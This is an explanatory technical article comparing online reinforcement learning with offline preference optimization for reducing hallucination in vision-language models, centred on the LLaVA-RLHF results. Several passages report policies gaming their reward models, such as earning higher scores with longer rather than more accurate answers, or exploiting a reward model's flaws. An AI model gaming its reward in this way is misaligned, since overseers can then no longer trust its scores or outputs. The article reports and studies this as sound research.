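# Online reinforcement learning and offline preference optimization against hallucination in vision-language models

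## Hallucination in vision-language models and the two ways to train against it

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Such models can caption photographs, answer questions about charts and describe a room to someone who cannot see it. Their answers often include content that the image does not support, such as an absent object, a wrong colour or a wrong count. Researchers call this hallucination. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people check answers to 146 prompts from GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision-language model, and they found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers. Most of the prompts came from a benchmark designed to provoke errors. Later models still hallucinate. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on a set of everyday photographs,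 and 15.1% of the objects it mentioned were missing from the photographs' labels.

Researchers train vision-language models against hallucination in two ways. Online reinforcement learning samples new answers from the model during training, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Offline preference optimization learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers collected before training. The offline method is simpler and usually needs less compute, but the online method trains on the model's current mistakes. Published experiments give mixed results on which method removes more hallucination for the same labels and computing time.

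### How the models work, and why they hallucinate

LLaVA, an open model behind many of these experiments, has three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector, which is a single linear layer, maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then uses the mapped vectors and the user's prompt to produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The whole system assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y, given the image and prompt, together written x. The model being trained is called the policy.

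Take an invented photograph of a kitchen. A woman is cutting bread at a table with a knife. There is a cup on the table, a cat on a chair, an oven and a sink. There is no bowl and no refrigerator. Two answers to "Describe this image" might run:

- Short answer: "A woman is cutting bread at a table while a cat sleeps on a chair."
- Long answer: "A woman is cutting bread with a knife at a table, next to a cup and a bowl. A cat sleeps on a chair, and a refrigerator stands beside the sink."

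The refrigerator probably comes from language habits. The model predicts each token from the image and the preceding text, but its language model was first trained on text alone, where kitchens often have refrigerators. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues tested this explanation on earlier captioning systems in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They trained one network to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared the captioning errors with each network's predictions. The systems that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the text-only network. For example, one caption for a plate of broccoli mentioned a fork that wasn't in the image.

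Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated the ten most common living-room objects at a rate of 25.2% across all test images and 41.8% in images of living rooms. Averaged over living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, the increase was 9.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0 for GPT-4V. But Qwen-VL's rate fell by 4.1 points in bathrooms.

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024) showed this more directly in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, a study from Apple. They hid part of the image from the language model by masking image vectors at random. Given the whole picture of a parking meter, LLaVA 1.6 identified it correctly. It named a mailbox with about 98% of the vectors masked, a fire hydrant with 99% masked, and a person's face with all of them masked. The researchers supplied the opening of each sentence, which left the model little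 room to say it didn't know, but the example does show the model replacing missing visual information with fluent text.

Training data is a second cause of hallucination. Much of LLaVA's instruction data was written by a text-only GPT-4 working from captions and object positions, so some of it describes things that are not in the images. Correct data can also cause hallucination, according to *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2024). Suppose a human annotator names a café after reading its sign, but the image encoder doesn't capture the sign clearly enough for the model to read it. Supervised training still raises the probability of the correct name, which the model can only guess. Over thousands of such examples, the model learns to state details it cannot see.

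That argument is about what the training loss rewards, and no experiment in the paper isolates the effect. Two other results give indirect evidence of how much cleaner data helps. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Muffin on VQAv2, a set of questions with human answers, and the share of its answers that human evaluators found to contain a hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1%. Sun and colleagues used a model that scores answers to filter out between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's instruction data, retrained, and saw almost no change on their hallucination benchmark. They suspected that the filter was weak and that the training lacked a negative signal, since supervised examples show a model what to write but never mark its own mistakes. Both families of preference training supply that signal.

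### Measuring hallucination

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, counts objects. A program extracts the object words from a caption, maps synonyms to 80 categories (so "player" becomes "person"), and compares them with the labels and human captions of COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. It yields two numbers:

CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

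CHAIRₛ = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

In the kitchen example, the short answer mentions four countable objects (woman, table, cat, chair; bread is not among the 80), and all four are real. The long answer mentions nine, of which two are false, so its CHAIRᵢ is 2/9, or 22%. The original captions were one sentence long. Current papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) use detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens and count CHAIRₛ per caption, which gives each caption many more chances to include a hallucinated object. Yu and colleagues' version of Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions under eight different prompts. It reports a response-level rate, which is the share of answers with a hallucinated object, and a mention-level rate, which is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated.

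Coverage is the share of the objects in the image that the answer mentions. The kitchen has eight objects on the COCO list, so the short answer covers 50% and the long one 87.5%. The benchmark *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports coverage by default. It has 1,004 images, chosen to avoid the widely used training sets. For each image, people labelled the visible objects, their attributes and the contacts between them, and listed absent objects that a model might plausibly mention. AMBER also reports the share of mentions that are hallucinated, the share of answers with any hallucination, and the share of mentions that match the listed absent objects. It also has a yes/no part.

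Hallucination scores depend on how they are averaged. AMBER computes each score per answer and then averages, while CHAIR on COCO pools all the counts, as *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. For the two kitchen answers, pooling gives 2/13, or 15%, and averaging gives 11%. Whether a score counts objects or answers matters even more. In AMBER's first results, GPT-4V hallucinated 4.6% of the objects it mentioned and Qwen-VL 5.5%, but 30.7% of GPT-4V's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. This is probably because GPT-4V said more per answer, since it covered 67.1% of the objects and Qwen-VL covered 49.4%.

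MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, tests for more than object hallucinations. Its 96 open questions cover topics such as attributes, counts and positions, and were selected because an early LLaVA model got them wrong. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6. Ratings of 3 and above mean no hallucination, and more informative answers rate higher both above and below that threshold. The benchmark reports the average rating as its score and the share of answers with a hallucination as its hallucination rate. The score can improve while the rate stays the same, because an answer that moves from 0 to 2 raises the score but still counts as hallucinated. An uninformative answer without a hallucination gets a 3, one point more than a detailed answer with a single error, and Sun and colleagues warn that evasive answers can do well.

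The greater weakness is that this judge doesn't receive the image. It gets only a list of object names and a human-written answer, so if a model mentions a cup in the kitchen and neither includes one, the judge cannot tell whether the cup is real. Sun and colleagues reported 94% agreement with human judgements on the answers of two models. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on these questions and used human judges to measure the hallucination rate. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed the wins and losses of two models, disagreed with the judge in 21 of 96 cases, and built a variant that gives GPT-4o the image. The benchmark also has only 96 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, which is larger than some of the differences papers report.

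*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of having them describe images. The usual version has six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three with the answer "yes" and three with the answer "no". The objects in the "no" questions are random, common, or, in the adversarial subset, likely to appear alongside objects in the image. The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall on the "yes" answers.

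POPE remains in use, for instance in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), but its labels are poor. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled all 500 images. Among questions with the official answer yes, 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous; among those with the answer no, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. A scooter was labelled as a motorcycle, for example, so a model that correctly answered no was marked wrong. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1. Such errors favour models that say yes readily, which is a problem when testing training meant to make models more careful. Amirloo and colleagues saw most of their trained models stall between 86% and 88% on POPE, and judged the official answer wrong or disputable in about 20 of 100 failures they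 inspected. Yes/no questions are also a poor measure of hallucination in long descriptions, where it is more common.

### Lowering the rate by saying less

Suppose a model describes 100 photographs with ten labelled objects each. Each answer names four obvious objects, with a 2% chance of error on each, followed by four background objects, with a 25% chance of error on each. On average that makes 108 false mentions out of 800, a mention-level rate of 13.5%, with coverage of 69%. If training then removes the background half of every answer, the mention-level rate falls to 2% and coverage to 39%. If errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one hallucination falls from about 71% to 8%. The model's perception has not improved, and it would still be wrong a quarter of the time if asked about the background objects.

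This happened when Long and colleagues trained a model with a penalty on each whole answer's hallucination rate and no reward for coverage. The mention-level rate dropped to 4%, but coverage collapsed. They therefore propose a Caption Score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the mention-level rate. In the invented example, this score falls from 77% to 56%, so the apparent improvement shows up as a loss. Amirloo and colleagues report coverage for the same reason. Without it, a lower hallucination rate is weak evidence that training improved the model.

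### Preference pairs and the shared objective

Both families usually start from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same image and prompt, with one marked as better (y⁺) and the other as worse (y⁻). Sun and colleagues told their annotators to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only in a tie. Under that rule the short kitchen answer is preferred, but besides not mentioning a refrigerator, it is shorter than the long one and leaves out the real knife, cup and sink. The label does not record which of these differences determined the choice, so a model that learns from many such pairs may learn that shorter answers are better.

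To turn comparisons into numbers, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by paired contests. It gives every answer a reward r(x, y) and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. A reward model is a network, typically a vision-language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, that learns r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Its loss is the average over the pairs of

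−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

This loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.13 when it scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower.

The policy then has to earn reward without straying far from where it began. Let π_ref be the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy. The objective is to maximise

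E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

with the average running over prompts x and over answers y that the policy itself produces. The KL term is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over those same answers. If the policy gives an answer probability 0.4 and the reference model gives it 0.1, that answer contributes log 4, about 1.39, and at β = 0.1 the drift costs 0.14 units of reward. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. A small one lets it chase reward.

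The penalty is there because the reward only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will exploit its flaws. In an early example, Rohrbach and colleagues compared supervised captioning systems with versions trained by reinforcement learning to maximise CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions that barely drops when a caption includes an invented object. For a system called TopDown, reinforcement learning raised CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

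### Three choices that the names run together

"Online", "on-policy" and "reinforcement learning" often appear as synonyms. They describe separate choices.

Online training samples answers as it goes, while offline training uses a set fixed beforehand. A separate distinction, between on-policy and off-policy data, is whether the policy would produce the answers itself. On-policy data consists of answers to which the policy gives appreciable probability, and off-policy data consists of answers it would almost never write, such as a description by a human or a much stronger model. Offline data can be on-policy, at least at first, as when we sample two answers from the model, label them, and train on the pair. Amirloo and colleagues note that such data goes stale because the policy changes during training and the pairs do not. Long and colleagues call their whole offline group "off-policy",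 although its preference data came from answers by the model they were training. In the terms used here, it is offline training on data that starts out on-policy.

The remaining choice is whether the reward is explicit or implicit. An explicit reward is a number from a reward model or from a rule, such as a lookup in object labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses an implicit reward. It treats β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) as the reward and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are both online reinforcement learning. The main algorithms combine these choices as follows.

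| Algorithm | When answers are sampled | Would the policy produce them? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | during training | yes | explicit, usually a reward model |
| GRPO | during training | yes | explicit, a reward model or a rule |
| DPO | before training | depends on who wrote the pairs | implicit |
| Iterative DPO | before each round | yes at the start of a round, less so by its end | implicit |
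| Online DPO | during training | yes | implicit, with a judge ranking new pairs |

The distinctions matter for online DPO, which uses DPO's loss but, like PPO, trains on answers sampled from the model during training. If it beats DPO on the same prompts with the same judge, the gain comes from the fresh answers rather than from reinforcement learning.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A controlled comparison of online and offline training would use the same base model, prompts, labels and computing budget for both. Most published results do not allow such a comparison. Sun and colleagues applied PPO to LLaVA with 10,000 human comparisons, while Yu and colleagues applied a variant of DPO to Muffin with 1,400 human corrections. A difference between the resulting models could come from the algorithm, the base model, the kind of label or the number of labels. Amirloo and colleagues criticized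 the field for this problem in 2024 and ran their own comparison on one model, LLaVA 1.6-7B.

Labels are the hardest item to equalise, because DPO needs preference pairs while GRPO needs a score for any answer the model might produce. Long and colleagues trained every method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but their offline methods learned from preference data that a larger model had annotated, and their online methods learned from exhaustive object labels on 5,000 images. Compute is easier to count, though papers often leave part of it out. An online run with Long and colleagues' settings of 128 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and 312 steps samples about 320,000 answers. A DPO run samples none during training, but the comparison should also include the earlier work of generating and labelling its pairs.

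## LLaVA-RLHF: PPO with a reward model started from the policy

In September 2023, Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, a version of LLaVA that they trained with PPO on human judgements about hallucination. They describe it as the first large vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2 write about images, but its reward came from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image and a text match, rather than from people comparing answers.

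LLaVA-RLHF is now dated, since its language model, Vicuna, is from 2023 and later experiments start from much stronger models. It still matters because its design is simple and well documented, and because its results already show the main difficulty with this approach. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on supervised data, turned a copy of the result into a reward model, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to score higher under that reward model.

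### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. In a language model, each token counts as one action, and the situation in which the model acts consists of the image, the prompt and the tokens written so far. A single PPO step goes like this:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch. These answers are the rollouts.
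2. The reward model gives each finished answer one score.
3. The training program subtracts a cost for every token on which the policy has drifted from the reference model.
4. The critic predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward is the token's advantage.
5. The program changes the policy so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely, within a limit. It also trains the critic to predict better.

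The next step starts with new rollouts from the changed policy.

PPO requires four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The critic usually has the same architecture as the reward model. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, so the critic also had 13 billion parameters and the four models totaled about 40 billion. At two bytes per parameter, separate copies would take 80 gigabytes, the full memory of one of their graphics cards, and training requires working memory on top of that.

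LLaVA-RLHF uses LoRA to save memory. LoRA freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. The correction is the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 64 used here, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 524,000 trainable numbers, or 3% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

Steps 3 and 4 are easier to follow with symbols. Let pₜ be the probability that the policy gave to token t when it wrote the answer, and qₜ the probability that the reference model gives to the same token in the same place. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) defines the reward for each token in the usual way:

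rewardₜ = −β · log(pₜ / qₜ), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token

Over the whole answer, the logarithms add up to log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), so this is the KL penalty from the shared objective, split up token by token. The score comes only at the end because the reward model learned to score complete answers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) found that a text-only reward model's outputs at earlier tokens were almost all meaningless negative numbers.

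If Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from token t to the end, and Vₜ is the critic's prediction of that sum just before the policy writes token t, the advantage is

Aₜ = Gₜ − Vₜ

The kitchen from the introduction has a cup on the table but no bowl. The prompt is "What is on the table?" and the policy answers "Cup and bowl". In this example, the reward model detects the error and scores the answer −1, and β = 0.1. All the numbers are invented.

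| | cup | and | bowl | end of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy, pₜ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Probability under the reference model, qₜ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| KL cost | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.041 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.018 | −0.069 | −0.041 | −1.000 |
| Reward still to come, Gₜ | −1.128 | −1.110 | −1.041 | −1.000 |
| Critic's prediction, Vₜ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
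| Advantage, Aₜ | −1.63 | −1.71 | −1.24 | −0.20 |

The word "cup" is correct, yet its advantage is lower than that of "bowl". A single score at the end doesn't show which word was wrong, so the error lowers the advantage of every token before it. These misassignments average out only over many rollouts. If another answer to the prompt is just "Cup" and scores 1.2, then both "cup" and ending the answer after it get a positive advantage there. PPO would then make the policy more likely to stop before "and", which avoids mentioning the bowl but also leaves out the bread.

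A good critic can assign the blame better. In the table, its prediction falls from 0.2 to −0.8 once "bowl" appears, so it already locates the mistake. Generalised advantage estimation, a method that most PPO programs include, uses these changes in the prediction. It first computes

δₜ = rewardₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

and then adds up δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ and so on, with λ between 0 and 1. (V after the last token is zero.) At λ = 0, "cup" gets an advantage of +0.08 and "bowl" −1.04. At λ = 1 the predictions in the middle cancel, and the result is the last row of the table. A low λ gives more precise blame if the critic is accurate and wrong blame if it isn't. Sun and colleagues set λ to 1, which relies on the critic least and leaves the most noise, while Huang and colleagues used 0.95.

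The coarse reward is still a problem. According to *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), existing multimodal reward models all give only one number per answer. The paper proposes a model that adjusts the advantages of individual tokens instead.

Step 5 uses a ratio ρₜ, the token's probability under the policy as it changes, divided by its probability when the policy wrote the rollout. The program maximises the average of

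min( ρₜ · Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ )

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common value for ε is 0.2. The word "bowl" started at a probability of 0.30 and has a negative advantage, so the update lowers it. Once the probability reaches 0.24, the ratio is 0.8 and the clipped term stops changing, so this rollout gives no reason to push the word down further. Should the probability rise to 0.39 by accident, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the pressure to bring it back down remains. (PPO programs usually rescale the advantages across the batch before this step, which changes their sizes but not how the limit works.)

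PPO needs the limit because it uses each batch of rollouts for several updates, and a policy can get much worse if it keeps training on old data. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2. It fell to −0.39 without a limit because the trained policy ended up far worse than the untrained one on one task.

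Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but hundreds of small moves can still add up to a large one. The KL penalty reduces the reward according to the policy's total distance from the reference model. The policy can still drift far if the reward model's score rises by more than the penalty, as happened in two of Huang and colleagues' runs with small text models. The KL term reached about 50 and 85 in those runs, which at β = 0.05 subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. Some of the summaries had turned into long strings of words without spaces, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

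### How Sun and colleagues trained the model

The supervised stage used 98,000 of LLaVA's synthetic conversations and 122,000 examples converted from human annotations. The converted examples were yes/no questions from VQAv2, multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and captions from Flickr30k. This stage produced 7B and 13B models, which Sun and colleagues call LLaVA-SFT+.

For the reward model, 28 crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000 ($5,000 including trials). LLaVA models wrote both answers in each pair, so the comparisons concerned mistakes that the policy itself was likely to make. The average labeler made about 540 annotations and the busiest made 4,006, more than a quarter of the total, so one person's judgement had a considerable influence on the reward model. At least one of the worked examples for the labelers, as published, contradicts itself.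 The first of two descriptions of a cat is marked as having fewer hallucinations, but the explanation lists an error in the first and none in the second.

PPO then ran on about 72,000 prompts: 50,000 from LLaVA conversations, 12,000 from A-OKVQA and 10,000 from VQAv2. Sun and colleagues used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation, because later questions follow synthetic answers that may contain hallucinations. Each PPO step sampled 512 answers and updated on batches of 256. The run made four passes over the prompts in about 500 steps, sampling more than 250,000 answers. β was fixed at 0.1.

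Most of this recipe comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a text-only comparison of methods for learning from preferences. The recipe rescales advantages over all 512 rollouts because rescaling them within small batches made training unstable. It also starts the critic as a copy of the reward model, which in early tests increased the reward much more effectively than starting from the supervised model. This makes sense because a copy of the reward model can already score finished answers and only has to learn to score unfinished ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces this practice to OpenAI's InstructGPT and describes it as standard.

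AlpacaFarm used a β of 0.02 for human preferences, a fifth of the value in LLaVA-RLHF. The larger β doesn't necessarily mean that LLaVA-RLHF stayed closer to its starting point, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. If LLaVA-RLHF's reward model spread its scores five times as wide as AlpacaFarm's, the difference in β would cancel out.

### Why start the reward model from the policy?

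A reward model for this task has to detect where an answer contradicts an image, and ten thousand comparisons are far too few to teach a network to interpret images. Sun and colleagues therefore initialized the reward model from their supervised model, so that it started with the visual and language abilities of the model it would score. They then trained LoRA adapters in one pass over the comparisons.

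Later work on text models supports keeping the reward model close to the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) ran PPO with many reward models and compared the results with the reward models' benchmark scores. When the reward model and policy came from different starting models, PPO worked much worse, and even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. A mismatch in starting model hurt more than a mismatch in training prompts. However, the usual starting model often doesn't give the most accurate reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found gains of 3% to 14% from replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best alternative of similar size. So the starting model that gives the best score on a benchmark of comparisons can be a poor choice for PPO. Neither result comes from vision-language models, where how well the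 reward model sees the image also matters.

The drawback is that the reward model also inherits the policy's blind spots. Suppose the policy describes a kitchen and adds a refrigerator that isn't there, both because kitchens usually have one and because the image encoder's output for that corner of the picture is vague. A reward model with the same encoder receives the same vague output, and its language model has learned the same association between kitchens and refrigerators, so it will tend not to penalize the error. Training on human comparisons can correct that association, but it cannot restore visual detail that the encoder has lost.

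In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that their reward model was weak and sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. They attributed this to flaws in the supervised model from which it started. Much stronger models have similar trouble. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested 16 vision-language models as judges of other models' answers, using examples chosen to be hard. GPT-4o picked the better answer 65.4% of the time, and Qwen2-VL-72B did little better than guessing. The judges failed mostly at basic perception rather than reasoning. Training a 7B model specifically to judge improved its score by 14.7 percentage points.

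On 500 comparisons held out from training, LLaVA-RLHF's reward model agreed with the labelers 65% of the time. Sun and colleagues note that this is close to the 69% agreement among the labelers themselves. It is also typical of the field. Huang and colleagues' text reward models, trained on about 93,000 comparisons, reached 63% to 69% depending on their size.

A reward model could still match a labeler's choices more often than the 69% of the time that two labelers agree. If each pair has a correct answer, and every labeler independently finds it with the same probability, then 69% agreement implies that a single labeler is right about 81% of the time, and a perfect reward model would match that labeler's choices equally often. Under the same assumptions, a model that matches 65% of the choices is right about 74% of the time. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so these numbers are rough, but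 they suggest that the reward model had room to improve.

The held-out test is also easier than scoring answers during PPO. Its answers come from models before PPO, whereas PPO keeps changing the policy's answers to raise their scores. Random errors in a quarter of cases would only slow training down, but the policy can exploit consistent errors, such as overly high scores for long and confident descriptions.

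### The scores rose but the hallucination rate did not

Comparing the supervised models with the same models after PPO isolates the effect of PPO. The full version of the training also gave the reward model written descriptions of each image and added some rule-based rewards. The ablation below separates the effects of these additions.

| | 7B before PPO | 7B after PPO | 13B before PPO | 13B after PPO |
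|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (0 to 6) | 1.76 | 2.05 | 2.43 | 2.53 |
| MMHal-Bench, share of answers with a hallucination | 67% | 68% | 55% | 57% |
| LLaVA-Bench (GPT-4's answers = 100) | 86.3 | 94.1 | 85.2 | 95.6 |
| MMBench accuracy | 52.1% | 51.4% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| POPE F1 | 82.7% | 81.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| POPE, share of "yes" answers | 47.1% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 39.0% |

On Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench, the average score rose at both model sizes, but the share of answers with a hallucination also rose slightly, which on 96 questions means one more such answer for the 7B model and two more for the 13B model. These differences are far too small to show that PPO made hallucination worse, and the test could have missed a real drop of a few points. But it gives no evidence of a drop, and the higher scores must come mainly from answers that GPT-4 found more informative.

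PPO raised the MMHal-Bench score by 16% at 7B and 4% at 13B over the supervised models, much less than the 60% improvement "over other baselines" that the paper's abstract reports. The better supervised data did more than PPO to lower the hallucination rate, which fell from 76% in the original LLaVA to 67% in LLaVA-SFT+ at 7B, and from 84% to 55% at 13B. Part of the 13B drop is an artefact, because the benchmark's questions were chosen based on the original 13B LLaVA's errors.

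Scores on the eight question types, with twelve questions each, show no consistent pattern. The benefit of this training should be clearest on questions about things that are not in the image, where the 13B model rose from 1.75 to 2.67 but the 7B model fell from 2.08 to 1.83. The 13B model also lost a full point on counting. Only descriptions of whole images and the miscellaneous category improved by more than half a point at both model sizes.

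On POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, however, PPO made the models less likely to answer "yes" without making them more accurate. Half of the correct answers are "yes". Averaged over POPE's three subsets, accuracy went from 83.1% to 82.9% at 7B and from 84.1% to 83.8% at 13B. F1 fell by about one point at both sizes.

PPO helped most on LLaVA-Bench, a set of about 90 questions on which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with those of a text-only GPT-4. Most of the gain came from complex reasoning questions, where both models scored near 110 after PPO, above the GPT-4 answers. Scores for image descriptions rose by only 4 to 7 points. LLaVA-Bench mainly measures how helpful an answer is, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that automatic judges may favour longer answers.

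Human evaluators also preferred the PPO models. Three evaluators, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared 96 pairs of answers at each model size. At 7B they preferred the PPO model in 35 pairs and the supervised model in 20, with 41 ties. At 13B the result was 49 to 11, with 36 ties. The 13B preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For the 7B model, Sun and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022 for the hypothesis that PPO is better, while a two-sided sign test on the 55 pairs that weren't ties gives about 0.06.

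The paper uses these votes, which record people's preferences rather than counts of hallucinations, to argue that the model became more helpful. The evaluators may have noticed fewer errors, and the GPT-4 judge, which cannot see the image, may have missed the improvement. The evaluators may also have liked the fuller answers, and one of the paper's examples fits this explanation. When asked where a photo was taken, the supervised model answered "at the Houston airport", which agrees with the human reference answer. The PPO model named the baggage claim area, the lobby and the George Bush Intercontinental Airport. Sun and colleagues present this as the more helpful answer, but the reference answer, which relies on a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas", supports none of the extra details.

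### What the ablation says about the reward model

Sun and colleagues trained the 7B policy in several ways to find out which part of the method mattered. "Plain PPO" here means PPO with a reward model that receives only the image, the prompt and the answer.

| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE F1 | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
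| Plain PPO | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Plain PPO | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| PPO with captions and rule-based rewards | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Plain PPO did not improve the score on the hallucination benchmark with either reward model. The larger reward model raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points over the smaller one and lowered the score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test of general visual ability, by 1.9. Sun and colleagues explain that the policy learned to earn higher rewards with longer answers instead of more accurate ones. This explanation fits the scores, although the ablation doesn't report answer lengths. It also fits the human preference for longer text in *AlpacaFarm*, where labelers chose the longer of two texts 62% of the time. A reward model can learn such a preference more easily than it can learn to check an image.

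The comparison between the two reward models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because they also differ in image resolution. The 13B reward model started from the 13B supervised model, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, while the 7B models take 256 by 256. This row also departs from the idea of starting the reward model from the policy, since the policy was the 7B model and the reward model started from a larger one with the same supervised training. Despite the larger language model and higher resolution, the hallucination score did not improve.

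More recent evidence also suggests that a large reward model isn't enough to solve the problem. *Perception-R1* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for visual reasoning, tried Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the reward model for visual perception. The perception reward rose quickly and levelled off after about 100 steps. From then on, the policy gave fewer correct final answers than one trained with the study's usual reward, which the paper takes as a sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model.

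The last row of the ablation shows the method Sun and colleagues call Factually Augmented RLHF. The reward model receives five human-written captions of the image (or written explanations of the correct answer, for A-OKVQA questions) both when it learns from the comparisons and when it scores rollouts. The policy never receives this text. The reward model can use it to detect claims that contradict the captions without having to identify the errors from the image itself.

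The same row adds rewards that follow fixed rules. A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points, and an incomplete answer loses 8. A length penalty varies by question type. For detailed descriptions, it is 40 points times the number of tokens divided by 896, or about 0.9 points for an extra sentence of 20 tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of that size corresponds to a predicted 71% of labelers preferring the longer answer. Few extra sentences will raise the reward model's score that much. For complex reasoning questions, length earns a small bonus instead. LLaVA-Bench scores rose most on these questions, but the bonus cannot be the main reason, since plain PPO reached almost the same overall score without it.

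The hallucination score rose, from 1.8 to 2.1, only when all these additions were used together, and the ablation does not isolate their effects. The captions may have improved the reward model's judgement, the length penalty may have cut off the parts of answers where errors accumulate, or both. MMHal-Bench does not measure coverage, which would help to decide between these explanations.

The increase is also small compared with the benchmark's uncertainty. The original 7B LLaVA scores 1.55 in the paper's full results and 1.3 in its ablation, though its other scores are the same in both. That gap is nearly as large as the effect of PPO on the 7B model. Sun and colleagues also did not train an offline method on their 10,000 comparisons, so the experiment does not establish whether PPO made better use of them than DPO would have.

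### The reward model as a data filter

Sun and colleagues also tried to clean LLaVA's training data by filtering it with the reward model, but failed. The filter should have worked if the reward model could recognise hallucinations. LLaVA-Bench scores barely changed either, at 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2 with 30%, 50% and 70% of the data removed, against 81.0 with all of it. It is useful to know that a model does equally well on 30% of its data, but a random 30% might have done the same.

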